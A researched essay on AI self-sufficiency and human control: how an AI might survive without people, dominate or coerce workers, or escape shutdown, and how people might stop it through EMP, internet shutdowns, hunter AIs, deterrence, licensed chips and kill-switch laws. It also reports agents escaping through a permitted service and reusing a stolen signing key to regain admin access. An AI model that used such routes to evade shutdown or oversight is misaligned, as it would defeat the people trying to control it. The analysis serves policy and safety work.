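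If an AI could make 99 of a server's 100 essential parts, the server would still stop once the remaining part failed and the spares had run out. How soon that happened would depend on the part. Suppose the AI had 10,000 servers and the part it could not make failed at a rate of 2 per cent a year. A store of 1,000 spares would last about five years, and it would then take roughly another 34 years to lose half the servers. If the missing part were something the site used up every month, such as a filter, the servers would stop much sooner.

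The chance of such a gap increases with the length of the chain. If production needs 1,000 separate skills and materials, and the AI has a 99 per cent chance of mastering each, it has only a 0.004 per cent chance of mastering them all. This calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast, because an AI could keep trying, redesign a machine to avoid a missing part, or take parts from dead machines. But it shows why an AI that had done well at each task it tried could not be confident of surviving until somebody had tested the whole chain.

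### How fast robots could multiply

Any self-sufficient AI would need a great many robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing and few of the robots could do much useful work.

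Denain and Rivière ask how quickly production of humanoid robots could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, though converting a car plant can be quicker. The scarcest components are reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's current output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went into them. Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030 manufacturers could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

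If Denain and Rivière are right, the number of robots is unlikely to be the main obstacle to Cotra's ten-year forecast coming true. But they assume that people run everything. They expect that factories making 10 million robots a year would take about 40,000 people to build and then 40,000 to 120,000 to staff. Their estimates also leave out robots that help to make more robots.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies how advanced AI might change society, think this feedback could lead to an "industrial explosion". In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then factories build copies of themselves, and finally manufacturing places individual atoms. The two discuss the case for the economy eventually doubling in size every week.

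The growth would be fast because its rate would keep rising. *The industrial explosion* suggests that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every doubling of the robots, the doublings take 1 year, ½ a year, ¼ of a year and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into two years. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, they fit into ten years. Physical limits must slow the growth before then.

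The time robots take to double in number has to halve six times to fall from a year to under a week. If the robots double once for each halving, a million of them would become 64 million by the time growth reached the weekly rate. If they double five times for each halving, they would become about 10¹⁵, more than 100,000 for every person alive, and raw materials would run short long before then. Weekly doubling is therefore conceivable at the fast end of Forethought's range but hardly believable at the slow end.

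Energy sets another limit. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that a factory powered by solar panels cannot double as quickly as the essay allowed. Today's panels typically take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Even if all their output went into making more panels, their number would double only about every eight months. For it to double every week, panels would have to recover their manufacturing energy dozens of times faster.

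The economic incentive for growth could still be huge. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. But it would have to run for 1,000 hours and replace the worker completely. Lee's robot with the worn-out elbow would earn about $5,000 before it broke down. Such rapid growth therefore depends on the reliability that Lee says is missing. Even if robots multiplied quickly, AI would not be self-sufficient as long as people had to repair them.

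### Whether killing people would be suicide

In some arguments about AI risk, a system kills everyone at once, before anyone knows there is a conflict. AI Impacts, a research group, objects that the AI would also destroy itself, because people run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips, which the group thinks last about five to seven years. Each step in making the most advanced chips depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and much of what their engineers know has never been written down.

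An AI that waited to learn all this until afterwards would be staking its future on untested skills, which makes little sense for a system with long-term goals. If it practised first, people would be much more likely to notice. AI Impacts points out that it is easier to tell whether an AI is running a chip plant or maintaining its own electricity grid than whether it is lying about its aims.

This is a good argument against expecting a sudden massacre by an AI that plans ahead. It applies less to an AI that has no long-term goals or overrates its own abilities, and AI Impacts concedes that some human murderers also kill themselves. The point about practice is also weaker than it looks. Companies may automate their chip plants and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons. People would then run the tests themselves and welcome the results, with no reason to be alarmed.

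An AI that needs people could still dominate them, as slave owners dominated the enslaved people they depended on. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

A reader of AI Impacts' essay complained that it ignores obvious ways an AI could reduce its difficulties. He wrote that the AI would need people for some time, but that the interesting question is how long.

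One way is to use the chips that already exist. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, the roughly 20 million AI chips that existed in late 2025 would take about 51 years to fall to 160,000, still enough to run 10,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Even at IBM's worst rate, with no repairs, it would take nearly eight years. An AI population prepared to stay small could therefore put off making chips for a long time, if it had robots to collect and install the existing ones.

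People who control the supply of new chips therefore have less leverage than the complexity of the industry suggests. If they refused to make more, they could limit how fast an AI population grew, but the copies already running might continue for years. Cutting off electricity would affect an AI much faster, because it needs a continuous supply. The same is true of cooling, and of any fuel or part that a site uses up quickly.

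An AI could also start from a small base, with perhaps one data centre, a power supply, some workshops and enough robots to maintain them. The base would not have to reproduce the world economy at once, because it could salvage parts from what people had left behind. Lee's objection about reliability is also somewhat weaker at this scale. He says that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could manage even if they broke down every week, by continually repairing or replacing them.

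People would have leverage over such a base only while it still needed deliveries, permits and builders, and they would have little even then if they mistook it for an ordinary factory. A base too small to make its own chips, motors or bearings would eventually wear out, but that might take decades, which is too long for anyone who needs to stop it now.

The remaining way is to keep human workers, and it asks the least of the robots. Lee thinks that an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost. He hopes that nobody would put up with it. The workers would not all need to know whom they were serving, though, and their reasons for working would determine how much power they had:

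- **Paid workers** can leave, and so can the suppliers and banks that the AI needs in order to pay them. Their leverage is real, but each of them gives up an income by using it, and somebody else may take the job.
- **Deceived workers** have the same leverage without knowing it. A warning that they believe could be enough to make them stop.
- **Coerced workers** know what they are doing but fear the consequences of refusing. The AI must be able to carry out its threats, so it needs other people or machines to enforce them, and those can also fail or change sides.

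Cotra suggests an AI might eventually keep its hardware running with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thinks the work is spread across too many places for so few people to do it. If the AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't.

As long as AI needs tens of millions of people, it can't pick them for their loyalty, and it could be stopped if workers in one essential trade refused to do their jobs. But most of those people also provide services that everyone else needs, so an electricity worker who wanted to cut off the AI might have to cut off a city too. If AI needed only a thousand people, it could choose ones who were willing or easy to frighten, and the rest of humanity would lose almost all of this leverage.

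## Destroying AI hardware by force

If the people who could switch off a dangerous AI refused, or if it had spread beyond their reach, others might try to wreck the machines it ran on. They would need to know where the machines were, and they would have to do more harm to the AI than to people. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet when the AI is in one building, which is why Michael Vermeer of RAND said that switching off a single data centre could be trivially easy. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the opposite extreme, an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

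He looked for global measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He also assumed that the AI could survive without human maintenance, which no system can do in 2026. He told Vox that people discussing such scenarios "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and he wanted to test three of them.

### Three last resorts

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics attached to them. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer expects large computing sites to be among the better shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid, which would stop any data centre without its own power supply.

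On 9 July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, the electromagnetic pulse set off burglar alarms, damaged a telephone link and put out about 300 streetlights, though most streetlights stayed on. The test is a poor guide to what would happen to a modern data centre, because Hawaii received a much weaker pulse than the ones Vermeer considers and its equipment contained almost no microchips.

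Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

People beneath the explosions would lose power, and with it much of their water supply, medical care and communications. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. An AI with backups or shielded robots could also recover while people were still without the computers and electricity they needed to fight it. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold. If people knew where the AI was, they could cut the power there instead. Otherwise, they would have to black out whole continents without knowing whether that would stop it.

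Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. It would stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and make it harder for the existing copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** The companies that run the internet's main networks could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
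- **Addresses.** The operators at the top of DNS, the address-lookup service, could switch off their servers. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer finds this more manageable. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could do without names by using numerical addresses.
- **Cables.** People could disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect everything in time.

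He considers the first two feasible for a while, as long as the AI can't find a way around them. A shutdown would also interrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and much of industry. It would contain the AI but not destroy it, because a copy on a disconnected server would keep running. People would have to organise the search for copies without the internet, and if they missed one before reconnecting, it could start spreading again.

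The remaining option is to send other AI systems after the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue AI needs. The computers' owners would lose that processing power too, and the vermin might be hard to remove afterwards. Building an off switch into the vermin would help, but the rogue AI might find and use it. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. To beat a capable opponent, it might need just as much freedom to act, and people could then lose control of it too.

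An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI would have a big advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines. It would not need to catch every copy at once, as long as it deleted copies faster than they spread. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

Vermeer suggests combining the three methods: AI tools first, an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and nuclear weapons only if everything else fails. But the methods interfere with each other. An AI tool that hunts copies over the internet can't reach the remaining ones once people have shut the internet down, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse that destroys the grid would also stop the data centres the tool runs on. Vermeer thinks even the combination might fail, and concludes that people must prevent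 such a crisis from arising.

### One site or a thousand

Destroying one more server takes little extra force. Stopping an AI that runs at sites around the world is harder because people must find every site, get somebody to act at each one, and succeed everywhere before any surviving copies can spread again. If they have a 95 per cent chance of success at each site, independently of the others, their chance of stopping the AI is about 60 per cent when it runs at ten sites and about 8 per cent when it runs at fifty.

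Part of this difficulty arises because Vermeer asked what one country could do suddenly. He left out cutting the power to particular buildings because one government can't do that worldwide. He points out that governments that had planned together beforehand could rely on many local and national shutdowns instead. Each shutdown would be easy, but it would be hard to persuade governments that distrust one another to act on the same day, when some of them might suspect that an enemy had faked the evidence.

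### Data centres under attack

In 2026 warring states attacked several data centres, though not because of rogue AI. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* calls Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf the first attacks on data centres in an armed conflict, but Microsoft had reported that a Russian missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre in 2022. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, told Scientific American that drone strikes that destroy data centres would become commonplace for the first time in 2026.

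| Date in 2026 | Attack | Effect on services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iranian drones damage two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain | Most local services still down after six months |
| 23 September | Russia destroys MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv | About 1 customer in 20 affected |
| 8–11 October | Ukrainian drones damage three of Yandex's six data centres in Russia | Key functions of all services back by 30 October |
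| 14 October | A drone hits a data centre belonging to Sber, a Russian bank | The site was reportedly still under construction |
| 18 October | A drone hits a data centre belonging to VK, a Russian internet company | None, according to VK |

The drone strikes on Amazon's sites started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used against the fires did further damage. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that after six months, more than 130 computing services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, with only five restored at each. In September Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored in only one of its three UAE zones. But most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By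 Iran Strikes*.

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, recovered much faster. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted more than 80 of its cloud services, including the one that lets other companies use its language model, YandexGPT. According to iXBT, the key functions of every service were working again by 30 October, about three weeks after the first strike.

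Yandex's engineers described the recovery in a broadcast that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti summarised on 2 December. They opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, and recovered more than 97 per cent of cloud customers' data. They spent weeks rebuilding racks of disks and piecing damaged files together, and restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files in the company's storage service. Meanwhile, taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received addresses by text message.

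The AI hardware may take longer to replace. Yandex trained AI models on three supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir, and Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that both sites stopped operating. Mint's *Decoded* notes that the supercomputers' Nvidia chips are hard for Russia to buy, though the long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an industry source who thought new equipment could take up to six months to arrive.

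These attacks suggest that bombing works better for delaying the training of a new model than for getting rid of an existing one, which can restart on a server or two from any surviving copy of its weights. MiroHost lost its building but still served about 95 per cent of its customers because it had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

But people did all of this recovery work. Yandex had engineers to rebuild the racks, and Russia's digital ministry helped it find spare premises. An AI whose owner and government both wanted it gone could expect no such help, so it would probably recover much more slowly, if at all.

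### Threatening each other's projects

Governments might also use the threat of attack to stop a dangerous AI from being built. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

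Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may dominate them if it succeeds, and everybody may suffer if it loses control of the system. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They could begin with espionage and covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. The threat of sabotage should deter states from starting such a race. Hendrycks and his colleagues think that this deterrence already exists to some extent, because AI projects are easier to disrupt than to protect. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing in advance what would provoke each response, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals check what goes on inside. They also want states to track advanced chips and guard model weights against theft, since sabotage is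 little use against a terrorist group with a stolen model.

Much of the criticism concerns how hard it is for rivals to observe AI progress. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual, and a decisive improvement in software might not change a data centre's appearance. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A state might miss the breakthrough it feared or attack a harmless project. Supporters reply that some vagueness is useful because a government that doesn't know exactly what would provoke an attack may be more careful to avoid one. This deters cautious governments, but a government that thinks it is about to win may choose to take the risk.

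The threat must also be very reliable if the project's success would be very valuable. Suppose a government values success at ten times the project's cost. On average, the project is worth attempting unless rivals have at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. To stop it, they must notice it in time and then attack successfully, so they would need to be about 95 per cent reliable at each step (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). A government that also feared losing control of its own AI, or being punished in other ways, would be easier to deter.

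Even a successful attack may only delay the danger, since the engineers and the backups survive. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre could also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent, so the threat is hard to believe. The attacks of 2026 don't settle whether deterrence would work, because the countries involved were already fighting. But the ability to retaliate protected neither side's data centres, which is a discouraging sign. Russia attacked at least six Ukrainian data centres before Ukraine struck Yandex, and Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) quotes President Zelensky describing Ukraine's strikes as an answer in kind.

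MAIM would be most useful before a dangerous model exists, while its training is still concentrated at sites that satellites can see. It would not stop copies that have already escaped. It also depends on data centres staying vulnerable, which some other strategists want to change. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and focus on avoiding disaster, however AI develops. Resilience would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to stop a reckless project.

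### Spreading out and digging in

The UAE is reconsidering how to protect its data centres from attack. It had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites unnamed officials and executives who expect a network of sites across the country instead. Some would be underground, and the most sensitive data might be kept inside mountains. The designers are adding interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

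Dispersing the hardware is a better defence for a finished model than for one still in training. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and Clubic explains that separating them by long distances slows the work and raises its cost. A company that only runs a finished model loses much less by spreading it out.

Burying a data centre protects it from bombs, but not from the people who work there. Companies have already put data centres in old mines and Cold War bunkers, which depend as much as any other on electricity and cooling from outside. Active defences also depend on the state, because aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, according to Scientific American. So these defences would mostly reduce the number of people able to stop an AI. In the UAE, the decision to shut one down would rest largely with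 G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. If he and the company refused to shut down a dangerous system, foreign governments would find it much harder to destroy in a buried, defended data centre than in an ordinary warehouse.

A site with its own power plant can run without the grid for as long as its fuel lasts. A nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, so cutting off fuel would take far longer to stop a site with its own reactor than one that burns gas. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner planned to restart in 2027, but that electricity will go through the public grid. Any reactor also needs licensed operators, whom a regulator can order to shut it down.

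Data centres in orbit would be the hardest to reach, but they are still experimental. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip. Google announced plans that month to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

Sunlight is stronger and steadier in orbit. Panels that convert a fifth of it into electricity would produce about 270 watts per square metre almost continuously, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need

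1,000,000,000 W ÷ 270 W per m² ≈ 3.7 km²

of panels, compared with about 25 square kilometres on the ground. It would also need more than a square kilometre of radiators, because there is no air to carry away the heat. Nobody could hide such a structure, and nobody could easily replace its failed chips. Nor would it be safe from nuclear explosions. The radiation from Starfish Prime disabled at least six satellites, but an explosion today would damage thousands that had nothing to do with AI.

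Technicians on the ground can't reach an orbital data centre, so its operator would have to switch it off by radio. The shutdown would be only as secure as the computers that send the command. If an AI took over those computers, people would have to regain control, wait for the chips to fail, or destroy the satellites and scatter debris through orbits that everyone uses. International law makes a country responsible for supervising its companies' activities in space, so the American government could order SpaceX to act. But SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, and it would own the model, the satellites and the rockets that launched them.

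## Off switches in chips and in law

While people still control the factories and the law, they could reduce the need for force by preparing ways to shut AI down. Chip makers could build accelerators that stop working unless someone keeps authorising them. Governments could require AI companies to maintain off switches and use them when ordered. As of December 2026, no major chip maker has announced such an accelerator, and no American law gives officials a general power to shut down a running AI system.

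### A chip that needs permission to run

In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed what they called operating licences for AI chips. A security module on each chip would let the chip work only while it held a licence key, which somebody would have to renew periodically. In 2025 James Petrie and Aarne described a version that puts the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip.

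An ordinary off switch needs somebody to send a command to the machine. A licensed chip stops when nobody sends permission, so people can turn it off without finding it. A typical design would work like this:

1. **Preparation.** The factory gives each chip its own identity and stores the licensing authority's public key in it. With this number the chip can check the authority's signature but can't forge it.
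2. **Request.** When a licence is about to run out, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority with its identity.
3. **Issue.** If the authority approves, it signs a message containing the random number, the chip's identity and the amount of use allowed.
4. **Check.** The chip verifies the signature and compares the random number with the one it sent, which prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
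5. **Expiry.** The chip counts down its allowance as it works. Counting operations is safer than relying on a clock, which the owner might turn back.
6. **Refusal.** If the allowance runs out before a valid licence arrives, the module blocks the chip's arithmetic units or slows them drastically.

A licence's length determines both how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect and how much damage a fault in the licensing service would do. Suppose chips renew only when their licences run out, and the expiry times are spread evenly. The last column of the table uses a 15-hour fault, about as long as Amazon's outage of October 2025.

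| Licence lasts | Half the chips stop within | Chips stopped by a 15-hour fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | All |
| 1 day | 12 hours | About 63% |
| 30 days | 15 days | About 2% |

Monthly licences would have been almost useless against the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents became administrators in less than 13 hours. Renewing licences early would protect chips against faults, but a refusal to renew would then take longer to stop the chips. For example, a chip that renewed a one-day licence every hour would always have at least 23 hours left.

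The authority also has to know which chips to refuse. A licence controls a chip, not the program running on it, so a rogue copy on a hospital's server would keep running under the hospital's licence. Once somebody had traced the copy there, the hospital could unplug the server. If nobody could trace the copies, the authority would have to refuse every chip to stop them. Licences would therefore be most useful against owners who won't cooperate, such as a reckless developer or a smuggler with a private power supply.

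### What today's hardware can do

Some parts of an off switch already exist in chips. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs load only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The Vietnamese report *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, from CafeF, says each GPU also leaves the factory with a digital certificate, used to sign measurements such as its temperature, power use and network delay. Nvidia can therefore check a chip's identity, but the chip can run without Nvidia's permission.

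Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses these measurements to estimate where chips are. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a chip answers within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* casts doubt on whether the method can locate a chip more precisely than by country.

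Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a chip, and customers could originally decline to install it, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. At the end of November, Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not said how it will punish companies that do not comply, and the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025.

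Nvidia's Sentry, introduced in September 2026, can intervene against agents, but not against chips. The German report *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, from Hardwareluxx, says Sentry runs on a separate processor, the BlueField-4, while the agents run on the server's main processors. Sentry checks the agents' communications with models and outside services against rules set by the data centre's operator. If an agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block its access or cut its connection, within milliseconds according to Nvidia. Its separate processor should let Sentry keep working even if an agent takes over the rest of the server.

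Sentry helps an operator that wants to control its agents, but it gives outsiders no power over the operator. Its protection also depends on how well the rules are written. OpenAI's agents escaped through Artifactory, a service they were supposed to use, so a rule that simply allowed traffic to Artifactory would not have stopped them. Sentry can also use AI models to look for unusual behaviour, but Hardwareluxx says it is unclear how reliably they would detect it.

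### Defeating or abusing a licence

The owner of a licensed chip could try to tamper with it. If one module does all the checking, a well-equipped laboratory might find a way to bypass that module. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. That could make unlocking 100,000 chips by hand too slow to be practical. But a single copy of a trillion-parameter model needs only 8 or 16 accelerators, and an attacker might still think those worth unlocking.

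Nvidia has had trouble enforcing a much milder restriction. In 2021 it limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally released software that removed the limit. The next year hackers stole company files, including certificates for signing software, and demanded that Nvidia lift the limit on its other cards. A chip licence would need much stronger protection, but it would still depend on the maker avoiding mistakes and preventing theft.

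A thief who copied the authority's private key could issue valid licences to any chip. An AI might well try this, since OpenAI's agents used a stored signing key in July to make themselves administrators again. The authority could reduce the risk by dividing the key among *n* organisations, any *k* of which could sign a licence together. A thief would then have to steal from *k* of them. But *n* − *k* + 1 organisations could block every licence by refusing to sign. With five organisations and a threshold of three, theft and blocking would each take three organisations. If all five had to sign, theft would be much harder, but any one of them could shut down every licensed chip.

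Governments might abuse that power. A state that controlled the licences could switch off a rival country's industry during a trade dispute, or shut down a company whose owner had offended the president. Foreign buyers are aware of this risk. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia in 2025 about suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and a compulsory American licence would give foreign buyers another reason to choose Chinese chips.

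In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected hardware off switches as "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that contains its GPUs. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose off switches, but the danger from hackers is real. Reber's argument is strongest against secret switches. A licence written into the sales contract would not be secret, but it would still give attackers a single target whose failure could stop thousands of machines.

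American lawmakers have so far focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to include technology that shows when chips have been moved illegally. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the act leaves room for remote off switches later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties want to add some of the act's provisions to the annual defence bill.

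### How much hardware a switch would cover

Most proposals would leave the chips already sold without a switch. If the stock of accelerators multiplies by *g* each year, every new one has the switch and none wears out, the share covered after *t* years is

1 − 1/*g*ᵗ.

If the stock triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the switch covers 67 per cent of the stock after one year and 89 per cent after two. Growth now seems to be slightly slower, so the table assumes that annual sales multiply by 2.5 each year, as Epoch's figures suggest. It also assumes, unrealistically, that every chip sold from January 2027 has a switch.

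| Year | Added, in millions of H100-equivalents | Stock at end of year, in millions | Share with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 0% |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 61% |
| 2028 | 208 | 345 | 85% |
| 2029 | 521 | 866 | 94% |

The share rises quickly because the industry is growing fast, not because old chips are disappearing. The 53 million chips without a switch could run about 3.3 million copies of the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Even if 9 per cent of these chips failed each year, about 40 million would remain after three years. The switch would therefore limit how large an AI population could become long before it stopped a small one from running.

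The longer a law is delayed, the more chips will lack a switch. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will have taken at least 22 months from initial design to first use, so a law passed now might not affect new chips until about 2029. By then the stock without a switch would be about 345 million H100-equivalents, six and a half times today's. A firmware licence might be added to some older chips, but only if their owners installed it. If the makers of a fifth of all new computing power refused to take part, coverage after two years would be 68 per cent instead of 85.

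### What governments can already order

*The Law of Stop* examines forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain some binding requirement to stop AI, but only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a running system. None covers accelerators or their power supply.

The review also analyses 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. In 632 of them nobody stopped the system, but someone could have done so with an additional legal power or a technology that didn't yet exist. The legal power was missing in 506 of these cases and the technology in 126. The pattern was reversed for autonomous systems, where 30 cases lacked the technology and five lacked the legal power. If that holds for advanced agents, a minister's power to order a shutdown will achieve little without a working off switch. But only six of the 30 cases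 involved software agents (most of the rest were vehicles or robots), and two language models did most of the classification.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to have a "stop" button or an equivalent. The supplier must provide it, and the organisation using the system must appoint people who can press it, but no public authority can do so. The organisation must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

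The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies chatbots and agents. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawing a model from the market doesn't by itself show that every agent using it has stopped, and the Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that.

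South Korean ministries and agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build the means to do it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets officials require that a system be temporarily suspended after a serious incident.

The US government got a model withdrawn without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it suspended access for everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline cited in *The Law of Stop*. Fable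 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

This shows that the American government can force a cooperative company to withdraw a product within hours. But officials improvised, and the order stopped far more use than it targeted. The government also published no specific finding to justify it. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

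President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. In an executive order of June 2026, he asked officials to design a scheme under which developers could show the government new models before release, and stated that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing. In September he and executives of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it does not cover halting a running system. His administration will evidently stop a model when it sees a reason to, but he has not accepted a standing legal duty to make that possible.

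### The American bills

The most detailed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, measured at American cloud prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

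Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction;
- unintended behaviour by the system kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
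- the system escapes control, for example by obtaining its own weights without permission.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after determining that one of these had occurred. The response would have to be proportionate, so it might begin with slowing the service or disabling one feature. The company would carry out the order, preserve the weights and records, warn users where feasible and confirm that it had finished, and officials would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to keep obeying in the meantime. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

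Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the larger fine would be about 15 per cent of its revenue. After 75 days the fines would total $1.5 billion, the EU's maximum for a company of that size. A company that expected to gain a decisive lead by defying the order might still pay.

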